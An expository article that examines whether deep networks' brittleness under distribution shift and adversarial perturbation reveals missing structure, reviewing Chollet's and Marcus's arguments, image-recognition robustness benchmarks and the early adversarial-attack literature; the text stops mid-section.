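# Brittleness of deep networks under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation as evidence of missing structure

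## What brittleness is, and the claim that it reveals missing structure

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations, arranged in layers. A training program feeds it examples and adjusts the strengths of its connections (its weights) until its outputs are right. These networks recognise photographs, transcribe speech and write text and computer code, and they often match or beat people on inputs similar to their training examples. They are also brittle, meaning that a change in the input that a person would ignore or not even notice can make them give an absurd answer with high confidence.

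Researchers agree that deep networks are brittle but disagree about why. The missing-structure claim is that the networks lack an ingredient of human thought, such as symbols or an understanding of cause and effect, and that more data or a larger network of the same design will not supply it. Its opponents blame training data that is too narrow, models that are too small, the training objective, or the geometry of inputs made up of many thousands of numbers.

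### Sketches and a panda

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard training material for image classifiers. Wang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built a companion set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches, fifty for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a classifier trained on the photographs, gave the right first answer for 12% of the sketches. Guessing would give 0.1%, so some of what it had learned applied to sketches, but its errors were strange. It mistook a stethoscope for a hook, a tricycle for a safety pin and, with 74% confidence, an Afghan hound for a mop. Wang and colleagues suspect that it was responding to local detail, such as the curve of the stethoscope's tube or the texture of the hound's fur.

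A smaller test in the same work used seven categories of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). AlexNet was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. It scored 87.7% when photographs were the unseen style and 54% when sketches were. The photograph score is slightly inflated because AlexNet had been pretrained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs.

The panda example shows a different sort of failure. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda that another ImageNet classifier, GoogLeNet, labelled correctly. They shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's own scale, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They chose the direction of each shift using the network's gradients, which measure how its error changes with each pixel. The picture looks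 the same to a person, but the network's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images. Random noise of the same size usually has almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

### Terms

Training examples come from a distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the probability of meeting input $x$ with correct label $y$. Distribution shift occurs when the examples a model is tested or used on come from a different distribution. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, a model trained on photographs of hounds may be given a sketch of one, and the correct label is still "hound". Under label shift, the categories change in frequency, as when a diagnostic model moves from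 a specialist clinic, where half the patients are ill, to a general practice, where few are. Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. Most of the argument about missing structure concerns covariate shift, because the correct label stays the same and a person can usually give it. Examples of covariate shift include new drawing styles, blur, odd camera angles and new combinations of familiar parts.

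The panda needs a tighter definition, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the usual one. A classifier $f$ assigns a score to every class $c$ and picks the highest. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a vector of changes $\delta$ is a successful adversarial perturbation if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

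The second condition limits the size of the change, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. This is the largest change to any single pixel value when $p = \infty$ and the ordinary straight-line length of $\delta$ when $p = 2$. Researchers set the limit $\varepsilon$ low enough that the true label should not change. The threat model consists of this limit and what the attacker may know about the model. A common threat model for small images allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range and gives the attacker full knowledge of the network.

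Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a threat model. The leading entry in an early version of the RobustBench table, from March 2021, had a clean accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a robust accuracy of about 67%. The robust figure is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it, and finding the true value would require checking every permitted perturbation, which is infeasible for large networks. Robust accuracy is also a worst-case measure. An image counts as a failure if even one permitted perturbation causes an error, although the model may be right at nearly every other point around it. The sketch score, by contrast, is an average over pictures that nobody designed to fool the model.

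A network's architecture is the pattern of layers and connections that designers fix before training. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, and it comes from the architecture, the objective and the training algorithm. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show why inductive bias matters with a toy case. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which the top-left pixel happens to be red. One rule that fits the data is to label the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. Another is to label it correctly if the pixel is red and incorrectly otherwise. Both rules are perfect on the training pictures, but they give opposite answers on any picture with a yellow pixel. Classical learning theory gives no reason to prefer either rule, because its guarantees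 assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, because its inductive bias favours the first. When a real network does fail under shift, its inductive bias has favoured a rule that people would not have picked.

### The claim as Chollet and Marcus make it

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, gave an influential early statement of this claim in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He described a network as a series of smooth geometric transformations that map points in one space, such as images, to points in another, such as labels. To learn such a mapping, the network needs closely packed examples, and the mapping stops making sense a little way outside them. He called this local generalization and contrasted it with the extreme generalization of people, who cope with situations unlike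 any they have met. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas engineers work out the physics and need one or a few. He cited the panda example as evidence that networks are brittle and that their mappings differ deeply from human perception. He wrote that more layers and more data "can only superficially palliate some of these issues".

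Two years later, Chollet put it more bluntly in the *Nature* feature *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* (Heaven, 2019): "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks." The current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, makes the same case against models four or five orders of magnitude larger and attributes their faults to curve fitting itself.

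Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reached a similar view through a very small experiment. In 1997 he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111), for example, a network would return 14 (1110). Adding units and layers did not help. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten concerns, including weak transfer to new settings, no natural way to represent hierarchy or causation, and the ease of fooling networks, and he treats many of them as extensions of this problem.

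Even binary numbers end in 0, so the input unit for the last digit was always off during training. The standard training method changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the weights on this unit's connections never changed, while the output unit for the last digit learned to stay at 0. A person sees the rule "copy the number" and applies it to every digit. The network had no variable standing for "any digit", and nothing in its design made it treat the last position like the others.

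In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) predicted that systems that do not build structured internal models of the world and reason over them will "forever resemble GPT-2". When GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the total at seventeen. Marcus called for a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods, a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning, and models of the entities in a situation that the system updates as events unfold.

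Chollet makes a stronger claim than Marcus. Marcus conceded in 2018 that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique"; he criticizes deep learning when these are limited, and he wanted to keep it as one tool among several. Chollet held that most programs have no equivalent network of practical size, or none that training could find. The qualification about size matters because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a 1989 theorem guarantees that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as one likes if the layer is large enough. A serious form of the claim therefore has to concern what networks of practical size learn from data that people can collect.

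Some of the forecasts have turned out to be poor. In 2017 Chollet said that no network could turn a product description into working code, however much data it had. By July 2026 Alberto (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was calling current models "fantastic" at code. GPT-5.6 had also scored above 90% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of adaptation to novelty, in which each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) reported that the best models scored below 1% on a third version, made of small games without instructions, when it was released. By September ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on that version.

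Chollet has a reasonable answer. His textbook reports that a 50,000-fold increase in the size of plain language models raised their score on the first ARC-AGI only from 0% to about 10%. Scores jumped in 2024, when systems began to search through lines of reasoning, or adjust their own weights, while working on a puzzle. He takes this to be the missing ingredient. But if the underlying network still has the old design, and further training has taught it to write out its reasoning, then the architecture never lacked the ingredient in the sense the claim requires. It is hard to tell from scores alone how much of the improvement came from training and how much from added machinery. For instance, the software around the September model let it carry notes forward as it played.

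### The proposed ingredients

Critics have put forward several candidates for what is missing.

- Symbols and variables. An equation such as $f = ma$ holds for values that nobody has tried, and Marcus wants networks joined to machinery that works the same way. Chollet's version is a system that writes short programs for itself, with a neural network guiding the search for them.
- Causal models. Height and vocabulary rise together in children. A network can learn the correlation, Marcus argues, but has no built-in means of representing that growing taller does not teach words. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Heaven that learning about causes requires agents that act and experiment.
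- Objects and parts. A person still sees a lion in a doctored photograph, on Bengio's account, because the mental model of a lion rests on ears, tail and mane and ignores incidental detail. Marcus adds the notions of object, space and time that developmental psychologists study in infants.
- Feedback. In the brain, later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones; a standard image classifier passes signals one way only. This idea owes more to neuroscience than to Chollet or Marcus.
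- Memory and search. The system should keep what it has met and recombine it when a new problem arrives, instead of answering from frozen weights in a single pass.

A recent experiment illustrates the last proposal. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system that searches for programs and uses no neural network. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger take this to show that neural and symbolic methods do better together. They may be right, but combining any two solvers that make different mistakes tends to raise the score.

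### From the failure to the missing part

The inference is that if a network fails on an input that people handle correctly, people have something the network lacks. People use symbols, causal models, objects and other such structure, and the architecture makes no provision for these. On this reasoning, the network lacks one or more of them, and more examples will not supply what is missing.

The early steps are fairly safe, provided that the comparison is fair. It may not be in the panda's case, where the researchers computed the change from the network's own gradients and had no way to do the same for a human eye. (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) notes that images optimised against several models at once sometimes look more meaningful to people.)

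AlexNet's failure on sketches shows that some difference between it and an adult matters, but not which one, so we can't infer from the failure alone that a particular ingredient is missing. The two differ in architecture, but also in experience. An adult has spent decades looking at moving, solid things from all sides and has seen a great many drawings, while AlexNet trained on photographs, which prepared it poorly for drawings.

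Marcus's copying network is a small example of the same point. It will copy odd numbers if its designer either changes its structure, by forcing every digit to share one set of weights, or adds odd numbers to its training set. Because either fix works, the failure alone doesn't identify missing structure or missing data as the cause. The structural fix does have the advantage that it needs fewer examples and extends to positions that no example covers. Convolution is the standard precedent. It builds into a network the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. Marcus accepts that convolution solves that one problem but doubts that the success generalises.

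### The rival explanations and what each predicts

The most direct rival explanation for brittleness is that the training data are too few or too narrow. The closing slides of *Neural networks are (still) not robust* (Carlini, 2021) recommend training on more data and training on the shift you care about. They repeat the second recommendation twice, since nobody can list every shift in advance. The best-known evidence that broader data helps is CLIP, a network trained to match internet pictures with their captions. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement reports that it equalled ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs, and narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and scores on harder test sets by up to 75%.

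A related view is that the models are too small. Its proponents usually cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods that use more computation have beaten hand-built human knowledge throughout the history of AI. Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as Go and speech recognition, and that common sense is open-ended.

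The objective or the training algorithm may also be to blame. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training examples but not resistance to perturbation, so there is no reason to expect networks to have that resistance. OpenAI offers a related guess that models "cheat" on benchmarks by training specifically for them. When its researchers fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve.

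On a fourth account, the network has made no mistake about the data. Some patterns in photographs predict the label in both training and test images, but are so faint that a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse them. People cannot see these patterns, so a network that relies on them looks irrational. Andrew Ilyas, explaining the idea to *Communications of the ACM*, contrasted these non-robust features with a dog's floppy ear, which still indicates "dog" after small changes to the pixels.

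The last rival explanation is geometric: small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$, each input shifts the total by only 0.00007 on average, but together they shift it by more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause of their vulnerability. They also tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under a perturbation that leaves the digits readable.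 The vulnerability therefore doesn't require depth, but it could still come from missing structure, since a linear classifier has no symbols or objects either.

As the table shows, these explanations imply different results when someone changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. Geometry and faint patterns apply mainly to perturbations like the one in the panda example, and narrow data applies mainly to shifts like the change to sketches, so the two failures may have different causes.

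| Explanation | With more and broader data | With a larger model | With the proposed ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing structure | Errors fall near the new data and persist further out | Little lasting change | Errors fall sharply, with no new data |
| Narrow data | Errors fall on each kind of input now covered | Little change unless the data broaden too | Little change |
| Too little scale | Some gain, if the model is large enough to use the data | Errors fall steadily | No more gain than from a larger plain model |
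| Wrong objective or algorithm | Little change under the same objective | Little change | Little change unless training rewards its use |
| Real but alien patterns | Little change, since more such data contain the same patterns | Little change, or worse as the model picks up fainter patterns | Errors fall only if it blocks the patterns, at a cost in clean accuracy |
| High-dimensional geometry | Slow gains at best | Little change at the same input size | Little change unless it reduces the directions that sway the output |

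The column for data is the hardest to apply. If a network trained on images from across the internet can recognize sketches, someone who believes more data is the remedy will call the problem solved, and Chollet can answer that sketches are now inside the training distribution. His answer is convincing only if someone can identify a kind of input that is still outside it. Handwritten digits were one such input for CLIP, whose training images hardly covered them, and it scored 88% on them, against 99.75% for people. CLIP is also a poor experiment for distinguishing between the rows, because its builders changed the data and the objective together, and for their best models the architecture as well.

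## Benchmarks of image recognition under distribution shift

Much of the evidence about distribution shift comes from running trained models on pictures that differ in some known way from the training photographs and comparing the scores with those on the original test. Because the models are already trained, one study can cover dozens of them. Three such test sets, all built around ImageNet, appeared in 2019.

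### Three test sets from 2019

The mildest of these benchmarks, ImageNet-V2, was meant to involve no shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it by following the original procedure for ImageNet's test set as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. Scores on a perfect copy would have matched the old ones to within about a point, but models lost 11 to 14 points. The best model, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

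The obvious suspicion was that ten years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated the old scores. To examine it, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions they came from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test, the second is the shift between the two distributions, and the third is chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for a point or so. Tuning should have hurt the later models most, since their designers had the most chances to adapt to the test, but those models lost slightly less than the earlier ones. The remaining explanation is the shift, even though the researchers had tried hard to avoid one. Keeping only the easiest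 of their candidate images recovered the original scores almost exactly.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 to the way its images were chosen. The new test set was meant to match the original on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows the named object. Estimates from a few workers are noisy, and images chosen for high estimates tend to be slightly less clear than those estimates suggest. After the researchers remeasured selection frequency and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Roughly two-thirds of the loss therefore came from pictures that people also found less clear, which makes ImageNet-V2 weak evidence of a defect specific to networks. Fisher vectors, a method that predates deep learning,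 also lost 11 points.

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately made a much larger change. Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, in a room, from the front. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and randomly assigned the object's rotation, the background and the camera position. They collected 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. The objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which makes the pictures easier than ImageNet's in that respect, but six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 still scored 40 to 45 points lower on the shared categories than they did on ImageNet. The newer classifiers did better on both tests, but the gap stayed large. Further training on ObjectNet pictures brought only small gains, which is evidence against the idea that a few examples of each new condition would be enough.

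ImageNet-C, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, uses software to corrupt the original test photographs in fifteen ways, each at five strengths. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and a little under 40% of the corrupted ones, averaged over every kind and strength. The advantage over the other two benchmarks is that each corrupted photograph has a clean original, so the drop can't come from a different choice of objects or a less careful check of the labels.

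### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new score against its old one, the points fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet it was

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2 ,$$

with both accuracies in per cent. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The formula can't hold everywhere, since it gives an accuracy of zero for a model that scores 18% on the original, but over the range of ordinary deep classifiers it is accurate to about a point or two.

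Later work found the same regularity on other tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on many distribution shifts and found that resistance to artificial damage like that in ImageNet-C seldom carried over to shifts that arise in real photographs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) also found near-linear relations on satellite images and wildlife photographs, with some exceptions, including a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

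The line matters because a raw drop is a misleading measure of robustness. A model may do well on shifted pictures simply because it is a better classifier all round. Effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues proposed, removes that part:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models. CLIP, the caption-matching network, supplies a worked example. OpenAI's 2021 announcement compared a large CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard classifier that had exactly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. For both models the line gives $1.11 \times 76.2 - 20.2 = 64.4\%$ on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, so its effective robustness is $-0.1$ points, or nothing. CLIP scored 70.1%, which is 5.7 points above the line.

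On larger shifts, CLIP far outperformed ResNet-101, scoring 72.3% against 32.6% on ObjectNet and 60.2% against 25.2% on the black-and-white sketches that AlexNet had classified poorly. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet's labels reduced this advantage, because it raised accuracy on ImageNet but not on the shifted datasets, which moved CLIP closer to the trend line for standard ImageNet models.

Before CLIP, the line was consistent with both missing structure and narrow training data as explanations. Six years of better architectures, from AlexNet to networks designed by automated search, moved models up the line but rarely off it. This could be because none of the designs had the missing structure, or because nearly all of them learned from the same photographs. CLIP's scores are harder to explain by missing structure. The model uses standard components and has no built-in symbols, causal model or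 object representations, yet it closed most of the gap on the sketches and the oddly placed household objects.

The first camp can still reply that CLIP's training set of 400 million web images already included such pictures. Researchers have since tested this by retraining CLIP-style models with such pictures filtered out, work that is covered with the experiments on training data. Another test is to invent pictures that the web is unlikely to contain.

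### LAION-C: distortions made to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, took this second route. LAION is a public collection of captioned web images, in versions of up to several billion, and many open models train on it. The researchers designed six artificial distortions and applied each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of about the same average colour.
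- Glitched slides strips of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes, each in the average colour of the patch it covers.
- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars over the scene.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small fragments of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid.

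The underlying photographs come from ImageNet's test set. Its categories were merged into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the test too. There are 273 photographs per category, which makes 131,040 distorted images in all. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage, so those corruptions are no longer new to such models. Second, recent models score high and close together on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C are lower and much more spread out. Third, LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 units compared with 40, on a standard measure of distance between image collections that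 uses features extracted by a CLIP network.

The second point is the weakest, because a test can be hard without being new. To check whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed for an answer, Li and colleagues trained a large web-trained model further on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so much usable information remained. This architecture can therefore handle the distortions after training on examples, although Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relies on cues no person would use. The distance measure supports the second point better, but it is relative. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the glitch effect here follows a publicly available program, so it is safer to call these distortions rare on the web than absent from it.

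Nineteen students provided the human scores, each completing 600 trials in a dark room, for a total of 11,400. In each trial, they saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of sixteen icons. They earned a cash bonus for good blocks. Their practice pictures had different distortions, to keep them from adapting to the real ones beforehand. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models and gave a subset of 48,000 images to two general-purpose chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the accuracy of a selection of these models in per cent, averaged over the five strengths.

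| Observer | All six | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| ViT-H (CLIP training on LAION) | 57.3 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet only) | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
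| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the three distortions that scramble the whole picture, and easily beat them on the other three. ResNet-50, the kind of network the early arguments were about, does far worse than both the people and the best models. A few years earlier, people did much better than models in similar comparisons.

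Two things weaken the result a little. It compares the best of 58 models with the best of a much smaller group of people, who had seconds to answer. Some models also probably won on the stickers largely without recognising the objects. At the highest strength the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that the successful models relied on the background around it. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to name whatever the stickers showed instead.

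The pattern of errors also suggests that the models were working differently from people. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracies alone would lead one to expect:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that two observers are each right 70% of the time. By chance they would agree on $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of pictures. If they actually agree on 75%, then $\kappa = 0.17/0.42$, or about 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Between models and people, Li and colleagues found values from 0 to about 0.4, much like those for older and weaker models. Accuracy had risen to the human level without the errors becoming more human. However, only one person saw each picture, so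 the experiment can't say how closely two people would have agreed on these images. (Other comparisons with human vision supply such figures.)

These results are a problem for the missing-structure claim. If the distortions really are new, the claim implies that models without the missing structure should do badly on them while people cope, but the best models did at least as well as people. The low error consistency still allows a weaker claim, that networks lack something people have but can often do well without it.

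### Vision-language models and overlooked objects

Scores look much worse on a different kind of test. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. The pictures show common categories of object in everyday scenes and city streets. An item is unusual because of how the object appears in the picture. For instance, it may be incidental to the scene or have an odd form.

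Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, selected the pairs of images and object names. Each scored how well a picture matched the name of an object in it, and flagged the pair if the score was very low or another category scored higher. Pairs that only one model flagged formed a simple set, and pairs that both flagged formed a hard set. People checked samples. The tested models then answered whether the object was present. Every question had a positive and a negative form, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

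GPT-4o scored 92% on ordinary pairs, 73% on the simple set and 65% on the hard set. Most of the other models lost 20 to 30 points between the ordinary and hard pairs. Two of them, LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL, missed more than half of the objects in the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the hard set from 64% to 73% but cut GPT-4o's score on the ordinary pairs from 92% to 78%. In a separate counting test, GPT-4o gave the right number of objects only 48% of the time on ordinary pairs, which have no shift, and 36% of the time on hard ones.

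It is unclear how much of this drop is due to novelty. A pair entered the hard set because two neural networks had done badly on it, so other networks were likely to do somewhat worse on it too, and LLaVA-NeXT even uses CLIP's image encoder. Lin and colleagues tried other scoring models and accuracies changed by only about two points, but those models also work by matching images to text. For closed models such as GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, the argument that the items are out of distribution rests partly on the models doing worse on them, which is circular. No people took the test. The benchmark shows that vision-language models from around 2024 overlook inconspicuous objects, but not whether the cause is unfamiliarity or difficulty. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones it covers.

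### Grouping 116 models by design and training

If robustness depends on a model's design and training, we might be able to predict it without testing the model on shifted images. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tried to predict it from the weights alone. They studied 116 models covering seven kinds of data, including text, proteins, audio and images. For each model, they measured how much accuracy dropped from familiar to shifted data and computed several statistics of the weight matrices. One of these is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all a matrix's directions divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. It is close to 1 when a single direction dominates and larger when strength is spread across many directions.

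Across all 116 models, the best single statistic had a correlation of 0.245 with the loss under shift. Grouping the models by training strategy raised the average correlation to 0.478, and grouping them by architecture raised it to 0.745. Grouping them by both, which gave 15 groups, raised it to 0.824. The direction of the correlation also varied, since a higher average stable rank was correlated with a larger loss among BERT-type language models but with a smaller loss among protein models trained in a similar way.

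The improvement is smaller than it looks. Bae and colleagues chose the statistic for each group after seeing which one fitted, and most groups are tiny. Five models in random order show a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, 13% of the time. With ten independent statistics to choose from, at least one would reach that level about three-quarters of the time. The real statistics overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it isn't small. The researchers also left out four models that contradicted their group's pattern. The pooled figure of 0.245 was bound to be poor, because it mixes losses on unrelated tasks, such as staging sleep from recordings and recognizing noisy photographs.

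As a fairer test, they wrote down predictions for three model families before measuring them, and got the direction right each time. But two of the families had only two models each, so a random guess at the direction would be right half the time.

The results for the 33 vision models are easier to interpret because all were tested on the same shift, ImageNet-C's random noise at full strength. In all five vision groups the larger models lost less accuracy, and in three of them size alone predicted the loss better than the chosen statistic did. This fits the view that scale helps. In the text groups, however, larger models lost more. That may be an artefact of using the raw accuracy loss, since a small model that is barely above chance on the familiar task has little accuracy to lose. The study doesn't use effective robustness, a measure designed to remove this kind of confusion.

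### Why a ranking can't name the cause

All of these studies compare models that other people built for other purposes, and those models differ in many ways at once. For example, EVA-G beats ResNet-50 by 48 points on LAION-C. EVA-G is a transformer, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and EVA-G also has about forty times as many weights and takes larger images as input. EVA-G was first trained to predict CLIP's features for hidden patches of 30 million images, so it also drew indirectly on CLIP's web data, whereas ResNet-50 was trained only to label ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain the gap.

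Some pairs in the same results come closer to a controlled comparison. A small and a huge vision transformer both had CLIP-style training on LAION and the same further training on labelled images. The small one scored 36.4% and the huge one 57.3%, which suggests that size matters a great deal, although the huge model also divides pictures into finer patches. ConvNeXt-XXL, a very large convolutional network with CLIP-style training on LAION, scored 54.8%, so the choice between these two architectures seems to matter much less, although the huge transformer had an extra round of training on a larger labelled set.

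## Attacks on image classifiers and the record of defences

An adversarial attack tests one network on one picture at a time, so researchers know exactly what changed between the input the network gets right and the input it gets wrong. A ranking of finished models doesn't give them this information. Researchers have also spent more than ten years trying to make networks resist these attacks, and their failures and partial successes are evidence too.

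### The discovery and the linear explanation

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a good classifier should ignore small changes to a picture, since a small change can't turn one object into another. Then they searched for changes that broke this rule, by a method that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes. Given a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for a picture $x'$ that minimised

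$$c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x') .$$

The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original, and the second falls as the network assigns more probability to the wrong label. Adjusting $c$ gives the closest picture the search can find that the network classifies with that label. On ImageNet, the altered pictures often looked identical to the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues stress another finding, that a picture made to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training examples, so the weakness was not specific to one network's weights.

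Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to many small changes adding up, and the same arithmetic explains why random noise does so little harm. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose that a linear classifier gives every input a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and that each input may change by 8/255. An attacker who matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight moves the score by

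$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8 .$$

With random signs most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.09 .$$

In a standard two-class model, a shift of 4.8 can lower the probability of the correct answer from 92% to 8%. Random noise would have to be 55 times larger to do the same, which is more than the full range of a pixel.

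A deep network has no single set of weights to match, but for small changes its gradient plays the same role. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the network's error $L$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big) .$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2015) tested the fast gradient sign method on a network that reads handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. People can still read such digits, but the network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network on both ordinary and attacked digits, with new attacks computed as its weights changed, cut the error rate on attacked digits to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size, which was not aimed at the network's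 weak points, left the error rate at 86% or more.

### Repeated attacks and adversarial training

The fast method takes one step, on the assumption that the gradient stays the same over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

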